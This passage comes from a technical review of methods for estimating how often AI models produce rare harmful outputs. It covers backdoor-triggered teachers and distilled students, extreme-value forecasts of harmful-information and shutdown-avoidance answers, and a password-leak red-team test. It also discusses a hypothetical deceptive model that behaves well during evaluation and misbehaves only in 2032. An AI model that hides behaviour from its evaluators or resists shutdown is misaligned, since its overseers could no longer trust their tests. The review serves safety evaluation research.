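| Qwen, at the end | 99.5% → 95% | 99% → 44% | 0.3% → 4.5% |
| Llama, random position | 99.5% → 47% | 38% → 28% | 0.8% → 8.1% |
| Llama, at the end | 100% → 97% | 71% → 6% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Gemma, random position | 99.9% → 79% | 14% → 26% | 0.2% → 5.8% |
| Gemma, at the end | 99.7% → 97% | 13% → 17% | 0.1% → 1.3% |

The Llama student became much more selective than its teacher, and the Gemma student with random positions became less selective than its own. A test that used only "tq" would still suggest that most students with the trigger at the end were excellent copies. The last column matters most for estimating the overall rate. If "tq" appeared in one prompt in a million, nearly all refusals would come from prompts without it, and an estimate based on the Gemma student with random positions would be roughly thirty times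 the teacher's rate.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using human answers to the same prompts and the fixed refusal on the 150 triggered ones. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students trained this way were almost as selective as the distilled students. The Gemma teachers responded to "tq" anywhere in a prompt, but students trained with it at the end responded only when it was there. Adding harmful examples to a surrogate's training data may therefore teach it those examples without teaching it when the teacher would behave the same way.

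### Dispositions and hidden abilities

Broad dispositions can pass to students through harmless text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher told to love cats could pass on the preference through number sequences alone. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same instructions as in training, and in 13% without them.

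The effect in Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026) persisted across model families. They made two versions of a Qwen teacher, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people to achieve a business goal. They then trained students from other model families, or from an older Qwen generation, only on the teachers' correct answers to science and reasoning questions. In tests that set a goal against a risk to people, the older Qwen student avoided harm 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. When the students wrote the text and the teachers only scored it, the figures were 28% and 36%.

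Much of this difference came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss reduced the difference by 29% in the Qwen student and 59% in another. However, a choice that a model makes in a third of cases is not rare. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between the students on two standard sets of harmful requests, and the effects were weaker with a second family of teachers.

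There is also evidence that students do not inherit a teacher's hidden abilities. For *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a small model on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. A little further training brought the Korean back. They also trained a randomly initialised student to match the suppressed model's outputs using forward KL. This student learned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language.

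Lee and colleagues also trained the bilingual model to match the outputs of a model that had seen only English. The KL divergence between the two fell almost to zero, but the bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model. A student with nearly identical outputs may therefore be a poor guide to what its teacher would do after more training. But they measured the speed of relearning, not how often the suppressed behaviour appeared.

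### A test of accuracy on harmful events

No published study appears to train a student specifically to reproduce the probabilities of its teacher's harmful events. A suitable experiment could plant a distinctive harmful behaviour in the teacher with several triggers, each a separate route to the event. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million and the teacher then shows the behaviour 90% of the time, that route has a probability of 9 in 10 million. A few hundred runs on triggered prompts are enough to measure the 90% rate. The behaviour would have to be much rarer than this without a trigger, which was not true of the refusals in Sumit and colleagues' teachers.

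Researchers could train students of equal size and computing budget on different objectives. One student would use plain forward KL on the teacher's text. Others would add a tail token, give harmful outputs extra weight and correct the odds afterwards, or treat the harmful region separately from the rest of the distribution. Another would use importance-weighted text from a proposal distribution rich in harmful outputs. A control student would train on the same harmful examples without the teacher's probabilities.

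The main score would be the error in ln q for each route, and the KL on ordinary text would measure how much each objective degrades the student elsewhere. At least one trigger should be missing from all the students' training data, because a student could otherwise succeed by memorising the known routes. Each objective would need several training runs, since the weather networks with nearly identical average losses differed greatly in the tail. The students should be compared with an importance-corrected copy of the target on the same total compute budget, including training. If the copy gives better estimates, a student is worth training only when it will be used for many more questions or when running the target on every sample would take too much compute.

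## Extreme-value fitting tested on held-out failures

In extreme-value fitting, the surrogate is only a curve with two or three parameters fitted to the highest observed danger scores, so it doesn't need a student network. Researchers can test its forecasts against the worst cases in a much larger held-out sample. In tests on language models, forecasts for up to 900 times as many queries were usually within a factor of ten. But the method fails if the worst cases come from a kind of failure that the evaluation set doesn't contain.

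### Peaks over a threshold

The method needs a danger score that varies continuously, because a yes-or-no event has no tail to extrapolate. The researcher chooses a high threshold u and, for every run that scores above it, records the excess x, which is the score minus u. For most standard continuous distributions, as u rises, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + x, given that score > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

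The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines what kind of tail it is:

- If ξ is negative, the tail is bounded, and no score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), so the tail is exponential. Each further step of length σ divides the probability by e.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls only as a power of x. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, notes that the mean is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the variance only if it is below 1/2.

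To fit the curve, the researcher finds the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. For k excesses x₁, …, x_k, this means maximising the log-likelihood

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ ln(1 + ξxᵢ/σ).

If she fixes ξ at zero, the best σ is simply the average excess.

Suppose she has scored 10,000 runs, 100 of them exceed u, the fitted σ is 1, and a score above u + 8 would be a harmful event. The estimated probability of that event is 0.01 × (1 + 8ξ)^(−1/ξ), which is 3.4 in a million if ξ is zero and 84 in a million if ξ is 0.2. If ξ is −0.2, the highest possible score is u + 5, so the estimated probability is zero. A hundred excesses are too few to tell these cases apart with confidence, because the standard error of the fitted ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√100, or roughly 0.1, which puts 0.2 and −0.2 each only two standard errors from zero.

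Lowering the threshold gives more excesses and a smaller standard error, but the lower scores may belong to the body of the distribution, where the formula doesn't hold. A common check is to raise the threshold in steps and see whether the fitted shape stays roughly the same. The theory doesn't give a minimum threshold. If the harmful outputs form a separate cluster with a probability of one in a million, the threshold may have to be inside that cluster, and a sample of 10,000 runs will probably contain nothing from it.

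### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get a continuous score from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the target's answer to that query shows the dangerous behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal every time in a small test, although p is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second. The score is

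ψ = −ln(−ln p).

It rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative, so every extrapolated score corresponds to a valid probability. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Calculate ψ for each of m evaluation queries and keep the ten highest.
2. Estimate the survival probability S at each of these scores, meaning the chance that a random query scores higher. For the i-th highest score, the estimate is i/m.
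3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which S = 1/n. This is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and the corresponding probability is p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

For example, suppose the line for 1,000 queries passes through ψ = −2.5 at S = 0.01 and ψ = −2.0 at S = 0.001. The score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 1,000 queries has ψ = −2.0, an elicitation probability of about 0.06%. The forecast for the riskiest query is ψ = −1.0, or 6.6%, among 100,000 queries and ψ = 0, or 37%, among ten million.

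A straight line in ln S is a generalised Pareto tail with the shape parameter ξ fixed at zero. Fixing ξ removes the main uncertainty in the earlier example, but makes the forecast wrong if the true shape is different. Jones and colleagues justify the choice by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar line. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the evidence for it comes from the held-out tests.

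### Results for harmful information and misaligned actions

The first tests covered instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract the information. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

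In most of these tests, the behaviour was a particular harmful sentence or a keyword within it. The target's exact probability of writing either one can be calculated in a single run.

The forecasts cover three quantities: the highest elicitation probability of any query, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen level, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. The third can be high even when no single query is risky. If a million queries each have a probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

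A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The 100,000 varied inputs were system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and p was the probability of choosing the misaligned answer. Both sets used log-normal as the comparison method. It fits a Gaussian to all the evaluation scores, so the body of the distribution determines its forecasts. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

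| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: highest probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest probability for any system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

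The differences in the second and last rows are large because the body of the distribution determines the tail. A modest underestimate of the highest scores then leads to a very large underestimate of how many queries exceed a given level.

For harmful information, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure of 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of those errors don't matter in practice, because some of the probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 orders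 of magnitude to 1.3.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

The very small errors for misaligned actions partly reflect easy cases, where some system prompt in the evaluation set already made the model choose the misaligned answer. When no prompt gave that answer a probability above 50%, the extreme-value method's average error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. When Jones and colleagues averaged the model's choices over ten questions instead of using one, the two methods did about equally well.

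A model can also give the same harmful information in many different sentences. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained the keyword anywhere. They used 500 answers per query when 100 had produced the keyword for fewer than ten queries, and they left out substances for which an early sample already contained a query that worked at least half the time. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17, compared with 0.47 when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation set. This test is closer to real misuse, but sampling can't measure very small probabilities. If every query has a probability of one in a million, even 500 answers to each of 1,000 queries will probably contain no success, leaving no line to fit. Importance sampling could estimate these small probabilities,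 so the two methods may work well together.

Red teams can also use the forecasts to decide which model should write their queries. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a fixed budget. The forecast picked the better option in 63% of cases, only slightly more than the 54% they would get by always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

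In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. The tests show that the method can extrapolate to more queries from that source, but not that it can predict how users will behave after release. Jones and colleagues also didn't compare the method with a generalised Pareto fit that estimates ξ from the data.

### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain why overestimates were more common. They compare the forecast with the highest score in the deployment set and divide the difference into four parts:

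forecast − actual maximum = rank term + curvature term − missing-mode term + remainder.

The rank term is present even when the true tail is exactly exponential. Let s be the rise in the true score threshold when ln n rises by 1, which is about 0.22 in the earlier example. When the line uses the top ten scores, the forecast exceeds the actual maximum by an average of 0.79s for a deployment ten times as large as the evaluation set, 1.53s for one a hundred times as large, and 2.26s for one a thousand times as large. A million simulated trials at each ratio closely matched these values. In the example, an excess of 1.53s raises the forecast probability to 6.6%, when the true probability is 2.3%.

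These figures imply that the predicted score rises about 32% too fast on average. The method fits ln S as a linear function of the score, then inverts the line to predict a score. Random scatter in the ten scores makes the fitted line too flat, so it reaches a given small value of S at too high a score.

The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the true thresholds rise more and more slowly and the straight line overshoots them, while a heavier tail makes the line undershoot. The remainder covers anything a local description of the curve misses, such as a maximum possible score just beyond the evaluation data.

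Schwarzer and Niekum checked this account on real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection. The rank term alone would give an average error of 0.79s when 5,000 conversations are used to forecast the maximum among 50,000. The actual average error was 2.46s for a toxicity score, 1.85s for the length of the reply and 0.35s for the probability of starting with an offensive word. Most of the scores they tried gave overestimates, and several seemed to be approaching a maximum value. But the improbability of a reply, summed over its tokens, gave an underestimate, with an average error of −0.66s, so even the sign of the error depends on what the score measures.

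They also found that no number of top scores works well for every measure. Fitting the line to the top 500 scores instead of the top ten changed the forecast for reply length from an overestimate to an underestimate of 1.51s, and increased the overestimate for average improbability per token from 1.13s to 6.65s. This is again the problem of choosing a threshold, because fitting to more scores includes more of the body of the distribution.

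### A failure mode that the evaluation set misses

The missing-mode term can turn the usual overestimate into a severe underestimate. Suppose that a fraction ε of queries trigger a separate and much worse kind of failure. The chance that m evaluation queries include none of them while n deployment queries include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

If ε is 3 in 100,000, a set of 1,000 evaluation queries has a 97% chance of containing none of the rare queries, and a deployment of 100,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The chance of both is 92%. In that case the forecast describes only the ordinary queries, and the actual maximum may be far above it.

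Estimating the shape parameter ξ doesn't help, because the generalised Pareto distribution is still fitted to scores from the same ordinary queries. Using more of those scores doesn't help either. A correction learned from other models or behaviours can remove a consistent bias, but two models with identical evaluation scores may have different hidden failures. Importance sampling also misses hidden failures when its proposal distribution leaves out a route to the harmful event.

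Elicitation probabilities can give some warning if a behaviour becomes gradually more likely from one query to the next, but a deceptive system may give none. Hilton's imagined model that misbehaves only in 2032 could have a negligible elicitation probability on every evaluation query and a probability near 1 on an input that convinces it that the year is 2032. A line fitted to the evaluation scores would not predict that jump.

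### Training the target to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the target so that the straight line fits it better. This is different from training a surrogate, which leaves the target as it is. They split a pool of queries into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, and fine-tune the target to reduce

Σ wⱼ · (forecast for rank j − actual score at rank j)².

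Rank 1 is the highest score in the deployment set, rank 2 is the next highest, and so on. The sum covers only ranks beyond the range of the evaluation data, and the weights wⱼ give equal importance to each order of magnitude of deployment size. Schwarzer and Niekum call this the forecastability loss. Its aim differs from that of conditional value at risk, which penalises high losses whether or not they were predictable.

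Training changes both the forecast and the actual scores, so the target model can reduce the loss by failing more often. This is easy because the forecasts are usually too high, and raising the actual failure rate closes the gap. In one run without any protection against this, the forecast for the worst prompt before training was equivalent to a 35% chance of failure, while the actual chance was 93%. After training, both were about 98%, so the model was more predictable but also slightly more dangerous.

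To prevent this, a mask removes any part of the update that would raise a risk score. A deployment query affects training only if the forecast for its rank is too low, because reducing the error then means lowering the query's score. An evaluation query affects training only if lowering its score would reduce the loss. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The split also has to change at every step. With a fixed split, the model learned to raise only the scores of the queries in the evaluation set, which improved the training loss but not the forecasts on new queries.

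### The password game and the gridworld

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, was given a one-word password and told never to reveal it. Each prompt's score came from the probability that the model's next token would be the password. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% ended in a string of tokens that an optimiser had chosen to make the model leak it. On average, an evaluation set of 44 prompts would contain 0.14 optimised prompts, and a deployment set of 891 would contain about three.

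Schwarzer and Niekum trained on 33 passwords, tested on seven others, and repeated the experiment ten times. Forecastability training reduced the squared error for the worst prompt about 60-fold, or about 75-fold with a simple linear correction to the forecasts. The correction alone, ordinary fine-tuning to lower the leak probability, and the two combined each reduced it less than 20-fold. Because the errors are squared, a 60-fold reduction means that the error itself, measured in orders of magnitude, fell nearly eightfold.

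Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. The forecast therefore became accurate for a model that had almost stopped failing, which is easier than forecasting a failure that still matters. The larger practical difference was in ordinary behaviour. On real WildChat prompts, the KL divergence from the original model was more than a hundred times larger after ordinary fine-tuning than after forecastability training. But ordinary fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps instead of 200, so that both methods used a similar number of model runs, and some of the extra drift may come from the longer training.

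The benefit was much smaller in the eight-billion-parameter version of the model, where the squared error fell by a factor of 1.44 (standard error 0.24) over three repetitions. The larger model's forecasts were better to begin with, which left less room for improvement. There was no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning at this size.

In the second experiment, an agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of layouts were full of traps, and the rest had none. Schwarzer and Niekum scored the agent by its regret, the difference between its expected reward and the best possible reward, which they could calculate exactly. They used 96 evaluation layouts to forecast the worst regret among 1,920 layouts, and repeated the experiment 30 times.

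Here forecastability training alone did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, reducing squared error 14-fold compared with 15-fold. With the linear correction added, the reduction was 52-fold for forecastability training and 26-fold for ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 6-fold for the correction alone. Forecastability training also made the agent better at its task, raising its average return by a factor of 1.27 and cutting its worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 1.18 and 2.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

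Neither experiment tested a new kind of failure. The seven held-out passwords faced the same kinds of attack as the other 33, and the held-out layouts came from the same mixture as the training layouts. Developers who already have examples of a rare failure mode can use the method to make it less severe and easier to forecast, but these results don't show that it works on undiscovered modes. Training on the forecast error also makes the forecast less independent as a safety test. If a model has learned to give regular scores on one pool of queries, those scores are weaker evidence about other queries.

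### A generalised Pareto head

Developers can also build an extreme-value curve into a neural network's training. *EVEREST* (Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček, 2026) does this for a network that predicts solar flares. One "head", or small output layer, gives the log-odds of a flare, and another predicts σ and ξ for the highest 10% of log-odds in each training batch. The training loss includes the generalised Pareto log-likelihood of the excesses over the batch's 90th percentile, along with terms that reward correct predictions. After training, developers discard the head that predicts σ and ξ and use only the flare probability.

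The head therefore doesn't extrapolate to unseen events. It also fits a tail to the network's own predictions, not to the strength of real flares, and its term in the loss doesn't depend on whether a flare occurred. Any benefit must come from its effect on what the rest of the network learns.

The evidence for such a benefit is mixed. In tests that removed parts of the network, the full version had a skill score of 0.75 for predicting strong flares within 72 hours. (The score is the share of flares predicted minus the false-alarm rate, so 1 is perfect.) Removing the extreme-value head lowered the score to 0.46, but also removing a second head, which models uncertainty, raised it to 0.64. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.15 and 0.37, so the order of these results could be due to chance.

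The threshold made little difference. The skill score stayed between 0.90 and 0.93 with the top 15%, 10% or 5% of log-odds, and longer training. However, the test data contained only 104 periods before a strong flare and 71,625 without one. The network's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.6 percentage points overall, but by 42 points when Žilinskas and colleagues looked only at the 104 positive cases. As in the weather trials, the second figure isn't a fair measure of calibration because it counts only the cases where the event happened.

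A surrogate for a danger score could use a generalised Pareto curve more directly, with an ordinary density model below a threshold and the fitted curve above it. The curve would then give the probabilities of unseen scores, and researchers could check those probabilities on held-out data, as Jones and colleagues did.

### Flows that cannot have heavy tails

Some density models can't produce heavy tails, whatever loss they are trained with. A normalising flow produces a sample by passing random noise, usually Gaussian, through an invertible network. The network is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between their inputs. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proves that a Lipschitz flow can't turn light-tailed noise, such as Gaussian noise, into a heavy-tailed distribution.

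For example, in one dimension, if L is 10 and the network maps zero to zero, the flow needs noise above 10 to produce a value above 100. Standard Gaussian noise exceeds 10 with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, while a Student-t distribution with ν = 2 exceeds 100 with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Raising L makes the flow fail further out, but for any fixed L its tail eventually falls much faster than the target's.

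A stronger divergence would reveal the failure but not correct it. The chi-square divergence between a power-law target and any such flow is infinite because the ratio of their tail probabilities grows without limit, so training can't make it finite by changing the flow's parameters.

Jaini and colleagues demonstrated this by training Real-NVP, a popular flow, on 10,000 samples from a two-dimensional Student-t distribution with ν = 2. Their coefficient of tail heaviness, which is similar to ξ, was 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for both the Gaussian noise and the trained flow. Yet the flow's average log loss on test data differed from the true distribution's by only 0.13, so a developer who looked only at average loss could easily have accepted the flow.

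Some flows can avoid the limit in principle because they include an exponential factor that can grow without bound. Jaini and colleagues found that this factor made training on heavy-tailed data unstable, and developers usually replace it with a bounded one. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) reports that later work extended the limit to other measures of tail weight, and that the limit also applies to the more flexible neural spline flows.

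The three main remedies change different parts of the model. Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with Student-t noise and let training adjust ν. In the same experiment, the flow's tail coefficient rose to 0.80, almost equal to the target's. On five standard datasets, though, the change made little consistent difference to average log loss. Heavy-tailed noise also works less well when different dimensions have different tails, because the network's layers mix the dimensions.

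*Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) keeps the Gaussian noise and adds a final non-Lipschitz layer that can stretch the tails by an adjustable amount. It reports better results than standard flows and earlier heavy-tailed flows on simulated and real data.

Pachebat changes the data instead, replacing each value x with sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|) before training and reversing this afterwards. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, so the network only has to learn a light tail. Pachebat first checks for dimensions that already have light tails and leaves them unchanged. Pachebat tested the transformation with flow matching, a related method that learns to turn noise gradually into data, on 144 artificial problems with up to 100 dimensions. This combination generally beat specialised methods on measures of the tail, and it was the only method with no severe failures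 in 2,880 runs.

These limits matter for surrogates that model activations or unbounded danger scores. Parulekar and Liu's better results with a Student-t distribution suggest that some activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The limits don't apply in the same way to a student that predicts tokens, because it can assign a suitable probability to any token in a finite list. A heavier tail also doesn't help when harmful cases form a small cluster among ordinary activation values, because those cases are rare but not extreme.

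## How a tail-weighted model can be validated

The simplest way to validate a surrogate is to run the target many times and compare the number of harmful events with the surrogate's predictions. If n runs produce no harmful event, the 95% upper limit on the true probability is about 3/n, because a target with that probability has a chance of (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%, of producing n clean runs. A million clean runs therefore rule out probabilities above about three in a million at 95% confidence, but they do almost nothing to distinguish a surrogate that predicts one in ten million from one that predicts one in ten trillion.

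Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion runs without an event. Measuring a probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 observed events, which means about 100 billion runs for a one-in-a-billion event.

A single harmful event can be much more informative than a test that finds none. If a surrogate predicts that the event occurs once in a billion runs, the predicted chance of seeing it within a million runs is about one in a thousand. A modest test can therefore refute an estimate that is much too low, but it can't confirm a correct one.

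The same limits apply to reference probabilities in benchmarks. Parulekar and Liu calculate that, for the rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the noise in the reference has a standard deviation of about 0.19 orders of magnitude. The estimators' errors varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so the references were good enough to compare those methods. They would be too noisy to compare two estimators that were both accurate to within 30%.

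### Scoring only the extreme cases

Testing a surrogate only on the few harmful events rewards exaggeration, because a surrogate that always predicts harm is never wrong on a case where harm occurred. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, the "extremist" described earlier beat a perfect forecaster when only extreme outcomes counted.

The same problem appeared in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. One of four models had the best scores for both variables over the whole period, but it no longer ranked first when scored on only the most extreme tenth or so of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which uses every quarter, gave a ranking similar to the original one.

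The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulations, the perfect forecaster scored best even on extreme cases if it had enough information about each outcome. Rare harmful outputs are unlikely to be that predictable.

Researchers can safely group cases by the surrogate's prediction instead of by the outcome. For example, they could collect all the prompts to which the surrogate gave a 1–2% chance of harm and check that harm followed in 1–2% of them.

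### Proper scores with almost no events

Proper weighted scores don't reward a surrogate for overestimating the probability of harm, but they can favour one that underestimates it when harmful outputs are scarce. Suppose the true probability of a harmful output is one in a million. Surrogate A predicts one in a million and surrogate B predicts one in a billion. Under the censored likelihood, each harmless output adds a penalty of −ln(1 − q), or about q, where q is the predicted probability. Over 100,000 harmless outputs, A's total penalty is 0.1 and B's is 0.0001, so B scores better despite its underestimate.

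If a test contains one harmful output, B's penalty for it is 6.9 higher than A's, and A scores much better overall. A also scores better on average across tests. But a test of 100,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no harmful output, so B, which is wrong by a factor of a thousand, scores better in nine tests out of ten. A test of three million runs has a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful output, in which case A scores better.

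Lerch and colleagues tested whether one forecast was significantly better than another, using samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. One forecast was a Gaussian. The other was an equal mixture of that Gaussian and the true distribution, so it was the better forecast. As the threshold rose, tests with the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood favoured the mixture less often and the Gaussian more often. Once the threshold is above every observation, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecast puts beyond it, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores better.

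Higher thresholds seemed to make the weighted tests more powerful when the Gaussian was the true distribution. Lerch and colleagues suspect that this was the same effect, because the better forecast in that comparison also had the lighter tail.

Weighted scores may not be worth using for such tests. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when one of two candidate distributions is exactly right, the most powerful way to decide between them is to compare their total unweighted log losses. In one set of simulations, the unweighted log loss had much higher power than the weighted scores at extreme thresholds, because typical outcomes also help to show which distribution is correct. That advantage disappears if harmful outputs form a separate cluster and ordinary outputs provide no information about it.

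### Tail properties that no score can identify

More data would solve the problem with surrogates A and B, but some properties of a tail cannot be assessed with scores, however much data there is. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, study which properties are "elicitable", meaning that under some score, a forecaster does best on average only by reporting the true value. The mean is elicitable, using squared error. So is the probability of a fixed event, because it is the mean of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. CVaR is not elicitable alone, but it is elicitable together with the threshold at which the worst cases begin.

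The shape parameter ξ, which determines how heavy a tail is, is not elicitable, meaning that no score always makes the true ξ the unique best answer. Brehmer and Strokorb's proof uses the fact that a mixture of two distributions has the larger of their two values of ξ, however small the heavier-tailed one's share. Suppose such a score existed, and a distribution with ξ = 0 were mixed with one with ξ = 0.5. As the second one's share rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the expected scores for answering "0" and "0.5" changes linearly from favouring "0" to favouring "0.5", so the two answers tie at some mixture in between. But the true ξ of that mixture is 0.5, so "0.5" should have scored strictly better.

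Under mild conditions, no finite set of elicitable quantities determines ξ either. Reporting the whole distribution doesn't help. If a correct surrogate shifts a trillionth of its probability to a much heavier-tailed distribution, its expected log loss rises by at most 10⁻¹², but its ξ becomes much too high.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) extend this negative result in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, proving that using a whole class of scores doesn't avoid the problem. They propose checking tail calibration instead, which the wind-speed researchers later built into training. They formally define it in the limit as the threshold approaches the highest possible outcome, but real data can test only thresholds that some observations exceed. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning that models with similar scores can predict different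 tails.

Researchers can validate the estimated probability of a specific harmful event if they have enough data. Held-out tests can also check an extreme-value forecast up to the largest held-out sample, but a good score there does not establish the shape of the tail beyond it.

### Setting the cost of each kind of error

When a benchmark supplies the true probabilities, researchers can score the estimates directly, but they have to decide how bad an underestimate is compared with an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu make this choice explicit with their Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

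B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, for t from p to q.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at each step between p and q, giving more weight to steps near zero. The parameter α (unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter) controls how much more weight those steps get, and the small shift ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. Parulekar and Liu then multiply the result by p^(α−2), so that a tenfold error gets nearly the same penalty whether the event's probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹.

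The table shows the penalties for tenfold errors when ε is negligible, along with the uses that Parulekar and Liu suggest.

| α | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 40.5 | None (equivalent to squared error) |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Neutral comparison of methods |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | Product safety (equals Itakura–Saito loss) |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 | Audit of catastrophic risks, lower end |
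| 6 | 17,500 | 0.05 | Audit of catastrophic risks, upper end |

At α = 6, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is about 350,000 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate, so an estimator could score well by overestimating every probability.

The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on the shift ε, which Parulekar and Liu set to 3.5 × 10⁻¹² in the neutral comparison. At that value, the penalty is about 30 for a one-in-a-billion event, ten times the penalty for a tenfold underestimate. For a one-in-100,000 event, it is about 3,400. An importance sampler incurs this penalty when it finds no example of the event, which happened often for the rarest tokens. In a separate check, though, changing ε by four orders of magnitude left the rankings stable.

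In the comparison described earlier, activation-space splitting ranked ahead of recombination at α = 1.5, and changing α to 2 reversed the ranking. Raising a second parameter, which gives extra weight to the rarest events, narrowed recombination's lead at α = 2 without reversing it. However, those events also have the noisiest reference probabilities.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of input. On the two-layer model, where the two methods nearly tied at α = 1.5, splitting had a loss of 273 on hexadecimal inputs, compared with 66 for recombination. On three other kinds of input, splitting had losses between 7 and 28, compared with 48 to 93 for recombination.

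For any α, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability p. But an analyst who is unsure of p should report different estimates for different values of α, because the factor p^(α−2) depends on p. Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 1.5, 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 2 and 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 3.

Researchers should fix α, ε and any extra weight on rare events before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose values that make their preferred method score best, and developers would not know which errors to avoid.

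### What importance weights can reveal

The true probability is unknown outside benchmarks, so researchers who use importance sampling often judge an estimate by its weights. Besides the effective sample size, the usual check comes from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015). This check fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 300 in a sample of 10,000, and estimates its shape parameter, k̂.

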